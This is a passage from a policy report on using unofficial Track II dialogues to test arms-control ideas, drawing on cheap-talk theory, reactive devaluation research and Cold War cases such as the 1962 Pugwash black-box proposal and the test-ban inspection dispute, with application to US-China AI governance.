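The assumed 80% accuracy is probably too high, and a test tends to be less accurate when the idea is easier to disown. Chinese experts who don't know that American officials want an answer may take the idea for one professor's enthusiasm and reply politely, or not at all. Their reply may also reflect only their own views. Experts who attend dialogues tend to believe in cooperation and want another invitation, which may be why the Track II group in Kimmel's survey was the more hopeful of the two. Mnookin (1993), in *Why Negotiations Fail*,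 lists this general problem, that an agent's interests differ from those of the person they act for, as one of four barriers to agreement.

These errors build up quickly. Suppose the Chinese experts' reaction matches their government's view 80% of the time, and the American participants interpret and report that reaction correctly 80% of the time. Their report is right if both steps go right or if both go wrong and the errors cancel out:

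0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

This is exactly the break-even point in the example. If officials then misunderstand one report in five, accuracy falls to about 61%.

Even experts who know their government's view may have reasons to misreport it. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no money or effort to send and commit nobody. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something and a receiver whose response to the sender's message affects them both. They found that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender reveals only which broad range the truth falls in. In their standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender always wants the receiver to act as if it were slightly higher. If the gap is 0.1, the sender can credibly convey at most whether the number is above or below 0.3. If the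 gap is 0.25 or more, the sender can credibly convey nothing.

How much cheap talk can reveal depends on how far the parties' interests overlap. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that the sender can reveal everything when the two sides' interests are the same, and nothing when they are completely opposed. The United States and China fall somewhere in between on AI, since neither wants an accident and both want to be ahead. A Chinese government that would never accept registration might have its experts sound interested, to find out how much more Washington would offer. A government that would accept it might have them sound reluctant, in the hope of better terms. So American officials could perhaps learn whether an idea is out of the question, but probably not the terms on which Beijing would agree.

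Telling the experts less might make their reactions more candid, because people who don't know that officials are listening have less reason to shade their answers. But they are also the least likely to have asked their own government what it thinks, so their reactions may be a worse guide to its policy.

A reaction would be more believable if misreporting carried a penalty. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, modelled people who communicate both by cheap talk and through a channel in which misreporting is penalised. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the results approach those of pure cheap talk. Deniability reduces the penalty for the people who respond to an idea as well as for those who raise it. A Chinese participant who sounds keen on inspections has promised nothing, and Beijing loses little if it later refuses them.

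The worked example gives a rough idea of the trade-off between accuracy and secrecy. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.125 units, and making a test completely leakproof saves 1 unit. So officials with a test that is 80% accurate could give up at most eight points to make it leakproof without being worse off. At 60% accuracy, the test would be worth nothing even if leaks were impossible.

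Accuracy really needs two numbers, however, because some groups are more inclined to say yes than others. Suppose the experts in one dialogue show interest 95% of the time when their government is receptive and 70% of the time when it isn't. If they show interest, the chance that Beijing is receptive rises only from 25% to 31%, which is too low to justify a proposal. In another dialogue, the participants mostly read out prepared statements against inspections, and show interest 30% of the time when their government is receptive and 5% when it isn't. If they show interest, the chance rises from 25% to 67%. That test is just about worth running, at +0.125, even though it usually ends in a no. American officials should probably take more notice of interest from a delegation that rarely shows it than from one that usually does.

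### Ways to get a better answer

Repeated meetings are probably the best remedy. Chinese experts who hear an idea in spring can ask about it at home and return in autumn with something closer to an official view. Participants also have more to lose from misleading the other side if they will meet again. Founders Pledge favours funding dialogues for several years with the same participants because this builds trust, and notes that trust affects how much people should change their minds when they hear something new. Repeated contact can also reveal that a counterpart is unreliable. But a government that has to decide before the next summit may not have two or three years.

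Participants with known ties to government can also make a test more informative. A Chinese expert who knows that the American across the table talks regularly to the White House will take the question more seriously and may consult superiors before replying. The reply is more useful mainly because the question looks more official, which also makes it somewhat harder to deny. Ties on the responding side are less of a drawback for the government running the test. Washington would learn more from a researcher whom Chinese ministries consult than from an eminent scientist who never speaks to them, and the researcher's presence does not make the American idea harder to disown.

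Officials can also compare several dialogues. Founders Pledge suggests checking claims from one meeting against other meetings and independent evidence such as satellite images, although it says coordination between dialogues is ad hoc and very limited. Comparison is more useful for facts than for intentions, because satellite images cannot show whether a government is willing to accept inspectors.

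Repeating a test also repeats the risk of a leak. Suppose each dialogue gives a correct reading 70% of the time, which makes one test worth +0.25. If officials raise the idea in three dialogues and propose it after at least two favourable reactions, their accuracy rises to 78%, but the expected harm from leaks triples and the exercise is worth −0.7. They do better to try one dialogue, go to a second only if the first goes well, and propose the idea if both reactions are favourable. This approach is worth about +0.38.

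Even that assumes the errors in the two dialogues are independent. If delegations to both come from the same few Chinese institutes, or follow the same guidance, officials may hear one opinion twice and mistake the repetition for confirmation.

### Who appears to be asking

People also tend to think less of a proposal when a rival makes it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. The best-known evidence is a 1986 arms control survey by Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and colleagues. They asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic nuclear cuts by both superpowers, varying only who had supposedly proposed it. When they named President Ronald Reagan, 90% of respondents thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The share was 80% when they named unspecified policy analysts and 44% when they named the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Ross (1995) uses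 this survey as central evidence for the effect in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*.

The figure for the analysts seems to support using Track II, because an idea from experts lost far less support than the same idea from the rival's leader. It also points to a flaw in the test. A government needs to know how the rival would respond to an official proposal, but floating the idea through a professor only shows how the rival responds to a professor. If reactive devaluation affects officials as it affected the pedestrians, some favourable reactions will disappear once the proposal becomes official.

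A related study at Stanford University raises the same worry. Students there rated the university's plan for selling its South African investments during apartheid, some before the university announced it and some afterwards. Those who rated it while it was still hypothetical liked it better. Ideas at a Track II meeting are nearly always hypothetical, so reactions there may also be more favourable than they would be after an official announcement.

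Later experiments used real proposals from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a peace plan written by Israelis. Participants rated it lower when they thought it came from the Palestinians than when they thought it came from their own government. In a second study, Jewish and Arab Israelis both rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side. Jewish hawks also thought a proposal from a dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people, so people can devalue a proposal even when it comes from their own government.

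Nobody appears to have published an attempt to directly replicate the 1986 survey. The most relevant contrary evidence concerns the Geneva Accords, a two-state agreement that unofficial Israeli and Palestinian delegations negotiated in 2003. Malhotra and Ginges (2010), in *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements*, had a survey firm telephone 450 Israelis. The interviewers asked each person to imagine that polls showed most Israelis supporting the accords, that polls showed most opposing them, or that there was no information about Israeli opinion. They varied Palestinian opinion in the same way, which made nine combinations with 42 to 50 people in each.

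Palestinian support made no clear difference. When most Palestinians supposedly favoured the accords, 48% of respondents said they would vote for them, compared with 52% when most Palestinians supposedly opposed them. Other Israelis' opinions mattered more: 57% said they would vote in favour when most Israelis supposedly supported the accords, and 39% when most did not. Respondents also seemed to prefer agreements that both sides liked or disliked equally, apparently because they thought such agreements were more likely to last. On average, 55% said they would vote in favour in those cases and 46% in the others, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

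The study weakens the case for a large and universal effect, but less than it first appears to. The interviewers varied what they told respondents about who supported the accords, not about who had proposed them. This information changed beliefs only slightly, raising respondents' agreement that most Palestinians supported the accords from 3.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale. With this many people, the four-point difference in votes has a margin of error of about twelve points. That would rule out an effect as large as the 46-point gap between Reagan and Gorbachev, but the study could easily have missed a modest one.

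The January 2026 poll suggests the same thing, since most Trump voters accepted a proposal that the question described as Russia's. But the poll had no second group who heard the same proposal attributed to someone else, so it cannot show whether the label reduced support.

None of these studies tested diplomats or Chinese officials. Diplomats spend more time on a proposal than phone survey respondents do, so its source probably matters less to them. They may also have sound reasons to discount a rival's offer. If a rival government knows more about its own technology than they do, its eagerness for a particular rule is a clue that the rule favours it, so a Chinese official who wonders why the Americans suddenly want registration isn't necessarily biased.

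### How a test can do harm

A rival may mistake an idea for an offer. If Chinese officials hear an American expert suggest registration without inspections, they may conclude that Washington has given up on inspections. They might then make a concession in return and learn from American diplomats that no such offer exists. The Chinese officials would feel cheated, and Washington would face a harder negotiation. A similar misunderstanding soured the test-ban talks of 1962–63, when Moscow thought the Americans had already agreed to a small number of inspections. Officials who know about an idea in advance at least have a chance to correct such a misunderstanding.

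Some participants want to signal to the other side. Responsible Statecraft's *Good news*, an opinion article about the 2023 meeting with Lavrov, argues that unofficial talks can hint at flexibility and so encourage people on the other side who want to compromise. It adds that the hint must have something real behind it to justify the risk. An official running a test usually can't promise that, because the government hasn't yet decided what it wants. Chinese reformers who stake their reputations on an American idea could look foolish if Washington drops it, and they would be less willing to help next time.

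An early refusal can also become a settled position. Experts who have never thought about how foreigners might inspect a data centre without seeing customers' files are likely to object. If they report the objection at home and a ministry adopts it, a later official who is more open to the idea has to overrule colleagues instead of starting afresh. In the worked example, an unfavourable reaction does no harm beyond the risk of a leak. But there is a 65% chance of such a reaction, so if each refusal did more than about 2.3 units of damage to the idea's later prospects, the float's gain of 1.5 would disappear. This is a reason to discuss the technical problems for a while before anyone asks whether the other side would agree, since the only drawback in a long-running dialogue is the delay.

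A leak can discredit an idea even when the test succeeds. In an experiment reported in Maoz's *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession* (2006), Israeli Jews read a news report about a compromise that Israel had offered. They rated the compromise higher if the report said the Palestinians had rejected it than if it said they had accepted it. The effect appeared among doves, who would normally support compromise, but not among hawks. Floyd Spence, an American congressman, similarly reasoned that the Russians would accept a nuclear arms treaty only if it was in their interest, and that such a treaty could not be in America's. Malhotra and Ginges quote him, though their own respondents did not generally think that way. If American voters do, a headline saying that China was eager to inspect American data centres could damage the idea more in the United States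 than a report that Beijing had rejected it.

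## Inspecting nuclear tests: the black box proposal of 1962 and the dispute over numbers

The closest precedent for foreign inspection of data centres is the argument over who should check suspected nuclear tests. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all testing, but got stuck on how many foreign inspections Moscow would allow. In September 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at an unofficial conference suggested relying mostly on sealed, unmanned instruments, soon called "black boxes". Three months later the Soviet government officially proposed using them. Soviet officials may have planned both steps, or they may simply have liked an idea their scientists brought home.

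### Earthquakes, inspectors and spies

A nuclear test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect. An underground test may release none, and then the main evidence is a tremor. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in all directions, whereas in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slide past each other, so seismologists can often distinguish the two using nearby instruments. But the signal from a small explosion is weak by the time it reaches a station abroad, and background noise hides the details that distinguish it from an earthquake.

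In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West concluded in Geneva that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American scientists soon produced data suggesting that this estimate was too optimistic, though Burr and Montford (2003) note in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the new data turned out to be misleading. Some also worried that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

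Washington therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of roughly one in five of the tremors that instruments could not identify. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator in 1962, explained the arithmetic in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such tremors a year in their country, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, and 100 tremors would have meant 20 inspections.

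An inspection might well have found nothing. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that American experts admitted in 1963 that a careful tester could probably avoid leaving proof, and that nobody had yet tried the inspection methods in a field exercise. The main purpose of inspections was to make cheating risky and to satisfy the US Senate, which would have to approve any treaty.

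Soviet leaders called inspection espionage. Premier Nikita Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the scientists who favoured it worked for governments "seeking to introduce spies into USSR". When he talked with the American ambassador at his dacha, he also kept bringing up the U-2, the American spy plane that Soviet forces had shot down in May 1960, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that conversation.

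His suspicion had some basis. Burr and Montford write that the belief that inspection would help open up Soviet society significantly influenced American policy. Even honest inspectors would have been a problem for Khrushchev, who wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". Soviet negotiators had nevertheless offered three inspections a year in July 1960, but in November 1961 they withdrew the offer and said that each country could monitor a ban with its own instruments.

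### The scientists' statement

The conference of September 1962 was the tenth in a series named after Pugwash, the Canadian town where 22 scientists first met in July 1957. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist born there, paid for that meeting. Rotblat (2001), a physicist who helped found the series, recalled that Soviet and Western scientists had almost no contact under Stalin, and that preparations for a joint conference began soon after his death in 1953. The control of nuclear weapons was one of the three main topics in 1957. In their *Statement of International Meeting*, the participants warned that their differing politics made it hard to issue agreed statements on controversial matters.

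Pugwash held two conferences in England in 1962, a small one on disarmament in Cambridge and a large, formal one in London. Dyson (1962) reported in *Pugwash 1962* that everyone who attended both found the small one much more useful, but the black box statement came out of the large one. Its American signers were D. R. Inglis, Richard Leghorn and A. Rich, and its Soviet signers were Lev Artsimovich, Y. V. Riznichenko and Igor Tamm. Leghorn and all three Soviet signers had been at Cambridge the week before, so they had some time to learn one another's views.

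The six proposed a large system of sealed stations that would record tremors automatically. An international authority would periodically check the stations and analyse the records. The scientists wrote that, with data from inside the Soviet Union, an international commission would "need to request very few on-site inspections". This implied that some inspections would be needed, which the Soviet government denied at the time. Some of the Americans at the conference said privately that they thought the West would be satisfied with very few.

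The United States had raised the idea of unmanned stations before the scientists did. On 28 August 1961 Dean offered to drop an exemption for small underground tests if Moscow would accept more inspections or more control posts, "manned or unmanned". The Federation of American Scientists newsletter (FAS 1962) reported that the United States had suggested unmanned stations in official talks as a supplement to manned posts and inspections, and that a review of this idea at Pugwash led to the statement. The scientists gave unmanned stations a much larger role, but a government that has already raised an idea in official talks has less need for unofficial participants to raise it.

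In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy denied that any American official had been behind the statement, writing that none of the American signers represented the government "or had discussed the matter with responsible officials". His denial alone proves little, but what American officials said to each other points the same way. On 12 February 1963, five months after the conference, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, sent the deputy head of the US disarmament agency a list of questions that the government urgently needed to settle (*Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*). The first was whether the treaty should include unmanned stations in the Soviet Union at all. Dean had told the Soviets in November that he had no instructions about automatic stations and was highly sceptical of the Pugwash reports, because no trained American seismologist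 had been at the conference. If officials in Washington had arranged the statement to test the idea, they had done little to prepare for a favourable answer.

Some American officials saw the conference as a way to reach Soviet scientists. Donald Brennan, an arms control analyst at the Hudson Institute (an American think tank), described an example in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (1963). An official in the defence secretary's office airmailed to London copies of a speech in which the deputy defence secretary had treated Soviet security concerns with unusual seriousness. Brennan and a colleague gave copies to most of the Soviet participants who spoke English. They reacted very favourably, and one promised to have the speech translated. But the speech was already public and stated the government's views, so handing it out was publicity rather than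 a trial balloon.

Brennan's notes also show that ideas could easily reach Moscow without any official plan. He explained to several Soviet participants how remote-controlled locks could stop a field commander from firing nuclear weapons without permission. Most showed little interest, but Artsimovich studied Brennan's sketch and pointed out that the headquarters holding the combination would become an attractive target. At the end of the conversation, he put the sketch in his pocket. Brennan expected him to take the idea home, but nothing in the notes suggests that anyone in Washington had asked Brennan to raise the subject.

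### Moscow adopts the black boxes

A Soviet trial balloon is more plausible than an American one. Western officials understood that the Soviet scientists had introduced the idea at Pugwash. Two of the three Soviet signers had also taken part in official test ban talks, Tamm at the experts' conference of 1958 and Riznichenko as a member of Soviet delegations to technical talks on seismic detection in 1959 and 1960. Officials in Moscow could easily have consulted either man before he left for England. Both knew that their statement contradicted Soviet policy on inspections, so they may have wanted permission before they signed.

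Later events would also be consistent with a Soviet attempt to test American reaction to the plan. Three Americans signed the statement, which Moscow could have seen as a favourable response. In early November 1962, hints emerged in New York, Moscow and Geneva that the Soviet government might take up the plan, and it did so on 3 December at the disarmament conference in Geneva. A week later it named three possible sites for black boxes and said that foreigners could help to deliver and replace them. It had not offered to admit any foreigners for a test ban since November 1961.

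But Soviet officials changed the proposal. The scientists had written that there would be very few inspections, while the officials argued that black boxes would make them unnecessary. This looks more like borrowing the convenient part of an idea than following through on a planned test. The Cuban missile crisis was also a much larger reason for a change of policy. It took place in October, between the conference and the Soviet proposal, and in its last days Khrushchev and Kennedy both wrote that they hoped to settle the test ban. Most analysts whom Jacobson and Stein had read thought the crisis was an important cause of the later shift in Soviet policy, if not the most important.

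On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year as well as the three black boxes. Inspectors would have to fly in Soviet aircraft with Soviet crews and screened windows, and could not carry cameras. He also wrote that British scientists had proposed the black boxes at Pugwash. Kennedy replied on 28 December that he had heard of them as a Soviet proposal, which some American scientists had discussed.

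Khrushchev credited British scientists with the idea, Kennedy credited Soviet scientists, and the Federation of American Scientists traced it to American negotiators. A government that had planted the idea would have had a motive to credit someone else. But American officials attributed Khrushchev's version to hasty drafting and saw other signs of haste in his letter. People who discuss a technical problem for a week may also disagree in good faith about who thought of the solution.

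Kennedy easily disowned the American signers, telling Khrushchev that they had spoken as individuals, that none was a seismologist, and that their signatures meant only that the subject deserved further study. His government had studied it and objected that the three Soviet sites lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, so stations there would help to detect tremors but would do little to show which of them were earthquakes. He wanted several stations around Kamchatka, in the far east, and Tashkent, in Central Asia. If Moscow had been testing American opinion at Pugwash, it had received a misleading answer, because the Americans who liked the idea could not speak for their government and lacked the expertise to raise this objection.

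The black box proposal gets grade 4 as a trial balloon because the order of events is the only evidence that officials in either country used the conference to test it. The lack of other evidence matters more on the American side, where many files are open and contain signs that officials had not made up their minds. It matters less on the Soviet side, because Jacobson and Stein relied on negotiating records, memoirs and interviews with Western and United Nations officials, and Burr and Montford relied on declassified American documents. These sources are unlikely to contain a Soviet instruction to Tamm or Riznichenko.

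### How "a small number" became three

Khrushchev also wrote that on 30 October Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, that two to four inspections a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten.

Dean gave his own account in a letter of 23 February 1963. In a short conversation in late October, he recalled, Kuznetsov asked whether the United States could accept two or three inspections. Dean said he answered "emphatically no", but added that the Soviets would find the Americans reasonable if Moscow accepted inspection in principle. When they met again on 7 November, Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had earlier spoken of a "small" number. Dean explained that "small" meant nearer to eight or ten than to two or three. According to Dean, Kuznetsov replied that Moscow would never agree to anything like that.

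Dean had reason to defend himself. William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, had asked him for the letter after Kuznetsov repeated the Soviet version in Geneva, and Dean hoped Foster would put it on the record there. Dean was writing more than three months after the conversations, and his account differs in places from Jacobson and Stein's. He remembered Kuznetsov reading out a memorandum from Khrushchev on 7 November, whereas they describe Kuznetsov reading a draft of Khrushchev's letter on 30 October. They also write that the Americans had suggested black boxes in private talks in New York before the Geneva conference resumed, which is hard to reconcile with Dean having no instructions about them. But Dean is fairly convincing about the figure. Kennedy had given the same figure in December on Dean's word, and Dean said he had reported the conversation to the State Department.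 His remarks in October were vaguer, and Moscow could have taken them as encouragement.

Wiesner's conversation did more damage. In late October he met Yevgeny Fedorov, a Soviet scientist he knew through Pugwash. A letter from the Pugwash Continuing Committee (1959) lists Fedorov among its Soviet members. Jacobson and Stein write that Wiesner wanted to get the negotiations moving. He told Fedorov that if Moscow again accepted a small number of inspections, he was confident that Washington could reduce its demand, which then stood at 12 or more. He hoped the two sides could then find a satisfactory number, but he did not mean to suggest that three or four would be enough.

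Soviet delegates gave the Geneva conference a different account, in which Wiesner had met Fedorov twice, in Washington and New York, and had told him that a quota of two or three inspections would open the way to an agreement. The American delegates replied that "no official representative of the United States" had ever said such a number was acceptable, but they never denied the Soviet account of what Wiesner had said. This hurt the American case with the conference's eight nonaligned countries, because Wiesner had explained the technical side of the American position to them. Some American officials conceded that the Soviets might have "honestly misunderstood".

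No available record settles which words Wiesner used. Jacobson and Stein interviewed him, and he read at least part of their manuscript, so their account of his intentions is probably his own. Khrushchev gave his account to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who visited him in 1963. He said he had persuaded the Council of Ministers to offer three inspections again on the understanding that this would secure a treaty. When Washington asked for more, he said, he felt betrayed and could not ask his colleagues for another concession. This account also gave him an excuse for the failure of the talks.

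A misunderstanding is still plausible. The Americans at Pugwash had talked of "very few" inspections, and Wiesner and Dean had talked of a "small" number. Moscow had offered three in 1960, so Soviet officials already had that figure in mind. They may also have taken the three vague remarks as independent confirmation of one another.

Of the three, only the remarks at Pugwash came from a Track II meeting. Dean and Kuznetsov were official negotiators talking in private. Wiesner and Fedorov were old Pugwash acquaintances, but Wiesner worked in the White House, and neither man was attending an unofficial conference when they talked. Wiesner was trying to persuade Moscow to change its position, and he made the case himself, so this report does not grade the conversation as a use of Track II. It does show how much deniability depends on who is speaking. Kennedy disowned three American scientists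 in a few lines and without visible consequences, but his delegates could not disown his own science adviser.

### Three against seven

Kennedy regarded eight to ten inspections as a large concession, since Washington had previously insisted on 12 to 20, and he told Khrushchev that he had hoped for a similar move from Moscow's old figure of two or three. Khrushchev thought he had already conceded enough by returning to three. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records that at private talks on that day in 1963, the Soviet diplomat Nikolai Fedorenko argued that if Washington could halve its quota, the original number had never had any foundation.

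The two sides met ten times that month before Moscow ended the talks on 31 January, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on them. They exchanged lists of seismic stations and agreed on three black box sites in each country, and the Americans dropped their demand for internationally supervised control posts. But the Soviets would not discuss how inspections would work until Washington accepted the number of inspections they had proposed. The Americans wanted to settle the procedures first, including who would choose the sites and how large an area inspectors could search. In February Foster told Kuznetsov that the United States could accept seven inspections. The United States also reduced its request for black boxes from ten to seven, but Moscow would not go above three inspections and three black boxes.

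A rough calculation shows how much the number of inspections might have mattered. If a country hid five tests among 60 unidentified tremors in a year and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 23% chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections, 36% with five, and 47% with seven. Intelligence from spies or satellites could raise these figures by pointing inspectors to the right places, but inspectors who reached a test site might still find no proof.

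Wiesner thought that five inspections a year would give adequate security, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, was reportedly willing to accept six. By June, Wiesner was proposing a way to let both sides keep their numbers (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*). About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. Khrushchev could keep his limit of three inspections for the whole country, and Washington would get two more for use only in the Kuriles. Wiesner reckoned that this would deter cheating about as well as a quota of five.

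The president's science adviser was much less attached to the black boxes, the central idea of the Pugwash statement nine months earlier. He told Kennedy that they would add "relatively little" to what the United States could detect with its own instruments and would complicate the system considerably. He suggested accepting the Soviet offer of three or dropping them altogether.

In *Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* (1986), recorded for the television series War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, Wiesner said that most of the people he worked with never expected to carry out an inspection. He said the quota was mainly meant to stop opponents of a ban from claiming that the Russians were testing in secret and nobody could prove otherwise. The exact number "really didn't matter", he said, and five would have been a good compromise. He blamed domestic opposition on both sides for the failure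 to reach it.

The Senate might have rejected a complete test ban even without the confusion over numbers. In May 1963 Senator Joseph Clark's staff counted at most 57 senators in favour of the existing American proposal, which called for seven inspections, and a treaty needed 67. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, also thought seven inspections too few. Wiesner himself later wrote that the administration had reason to wonder whether the Senate would have accepted a complete ban with any number of inspections. The misunderstanding probably soured the talks and made it harder for Khrushchev to compromise, but an agreement on five inspections would still have faced opposition in the Senate and from the Joint Chiefs.

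### The treaty without inspectors

In June 1963 Khrushchev publicly ruled out any inspections, and on 2 July he said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Negotiators from the three countries met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text in ten days. Their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The treaty left underground tests legal. Each country could watch for the banned tests with its own equipment, so the treaty set up no international system of control, with no inspectors on Soviet soil and no black boxes. Burr and Montford point out that the treaty made underground testing routine, which helped both superpowers keep developing weapons.

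Supporters of Pugwash often give it some of the credit for the treaty. The best argument for this is that the conferences helped scientists on both sides understand the problem and know whom to talk to. The black box statement may also have made it easier for Khrushchev to offer inspections again, since three prominent Soviet scientists had signed a text that accepted a few of them. But he withdrew that offer before the treaty, and the black boxes were meant for monitoring underground tests, which the treaty did not ban. American officials had been discussing a partial ban for years before the London conference, and in September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had proposed an atmospheric test ban with no international controls. Pugwash may have helped create the conditions for a treaty, but this one did not include its best-known proposal. Unmanned stations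 attracted serious interest again in the 1980s.

Cousins's visit to Khrushchev in the spring of 1963 is a clearer case of a private citizen helping the government. At Kennedy's request, Cousins told Khrushchev that the president really did want a test ban treaty. Kennedy wanted Khrushchev to believe that the message came from him, so this was a back channel rather than a trial balloon. Jacobson and Stein reported the request within three years. It reflected well on Kennedy, so those involved had less reason to hide it than they would have had to hide an unpopular idea about inspectors. Even so, it shows that such requests could become public quickly, and no similar account has emerged from the American scientists who signed the black box statement.

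## Soviet and American scientists on missile defence and test monitoring, 1964–1989

The black boxes of 1962 never became part of a treaty, but supporters of unofficial diplomacy can cite two later episodes that achieved more. One is the long argument about missile defence that preceded the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The other is a private project that put American seismometers near a Soviet nuclear test site in 1986 and led to American scientists measuring a Soviet warhead aboard ship in 1989. Whether officials used an unofficial channel in either episode depends largely on who started it.

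### Persuading Moscow to limit missile defences

Missile defences are designed to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. In 1964 American scientists told Soviet colleagues that both countries would be better off limiting them, and proposed a treaty. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that the Americans argued that a determined opponent could defeat any such system and that deploying one would set off a race between defences and missiles.

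A hypothetical example shows how the race would work. Suppose a country thinks it can deter an attack as long as 200 of its warheads would get through. If its rival builds a defence that stops half of all incoming warheads, the country needs 400. If it fears that the defence could stop 80%, it needs 1,000. The rival has then spent a fortune on defence and faces five times as many warheads, most of which will get through if the defence works badly.

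Two of the Soviet scientists who heard this argument had influence at home. Lev Artsimovich, who had signed the black box statement, ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, credits both with helping to persuade their government, but it took years. He also reports that Jeremy Stone, who later ran the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, made much the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey, and Kosygin rejected it. By then, if not earlier, American officials did not need scientists to raise the idea for them.

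The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), offers the best-known explanation of how foreign scientists could influence a state as closed as the Soviet Union. Power was so concentrated in the Politburo and the general secretary that a reformer who won over the leader could defeat strong opposition from other institutions. Soviet moderates also relied on foreign contacts for basic military facts that their own government kept from them. Founders Pledge thinks the Chinese system, modelled on the Soviet one, might be open to influence in the same way. Evangelista is less sure, and in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023) he asks whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access to leaders that Soviet scientists had.

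All of this concerns persuasion, which was only part of the explanation for restraint. Evangelista also lists rough equality in nuclear forces, the cost of the arms race and Soviet memories of the Second World War. Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, praised him for comparing the scientists' role with alternative explanations.

In a draft report of September 1972, which Evangelista found in the Academy's archive, Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements, including the ABM Treaty signed a few months earlier. He thought the meetings mattered because participants could "unofficially inform those government bodies" that handled the same problems officially. The report is good evidence that Soviet participants reported back, but weaker evidence that Pugwash had influence, since Millionshchikov was a leading figure in the movement and was generous in crediting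 it with the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

None of these sources names an American official who asked the scientists to try out the treaty idea in 1964. Such a request would have been easy to make, because the arms control world was small. Around 1960, one seminar run by Harvard and MIT included Jerome Wiesner, Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, all of whom later worked in the White House. Von Hippel calls some of the US–Soviet discussions an informal "backchannel", but he uses the term more loosely than to mean authorised messengers. He also compares independent scientists to scouts, whom officials sometimes welcomed because government agencies were afraid to explore new ideas themselves, but this doesn't show that officials sent them. The Americans also kept up the argument for years, whereas someone sent to gauge the Soviet reaction could have reported it after a meeting or two. The missile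 defence case gets grade 4 as a trial balloon.

The roles reversed in 1983, when President Reagan announced a plan for a vast missile defence, soon nicknamed Star Wars. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had taken over posts once held by Artsimovich and Millionshchikov, founded a committee of Soviet scientists against nuclear war. He told von Hippel that he wanted Soviet scientists to convince Washington, through American scientists, that missile defence was a mistake. Von Hippel judged the committee's direct effect on the American debate "negligible", but in Moscow it helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to plan cheap countermeasures instead of copying Reagan's programme.

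Velikhov brought home another American idea the same year. In March 1983 he discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons with the physicist Richard Garwin and others at a meeting between the two countries' science academies. In August the Soviet Union suspended its tests of such weapons and proposed a treaty at the United Nations that, in von Hippel's view, owed a good deal to a draft by Garwin and a colleague. Apparently no one in Washington had wanted to test the Soviet reaction to the idea.

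### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration wanted to develop new warheads and refused. Its officials said that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests, and that nobody could be sure they were not cheating with small ones.

That October, Velikhov met von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen and suggested that a private group might check that the Soviet Union was not testing. Accounts of how firm he was have changed over time. In 1989 von Hippel wrote that Moscow "might be willing" to admit outsiders. Von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) wrote in their obituary of Velikhov, *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*, that Moscow would be willing. Velikhov told the sociologist Metta Spencer, in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov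 at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, that he had talked to Gorbachev and to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, before he went to Copenhagen, but that formal permission came only afterwards.

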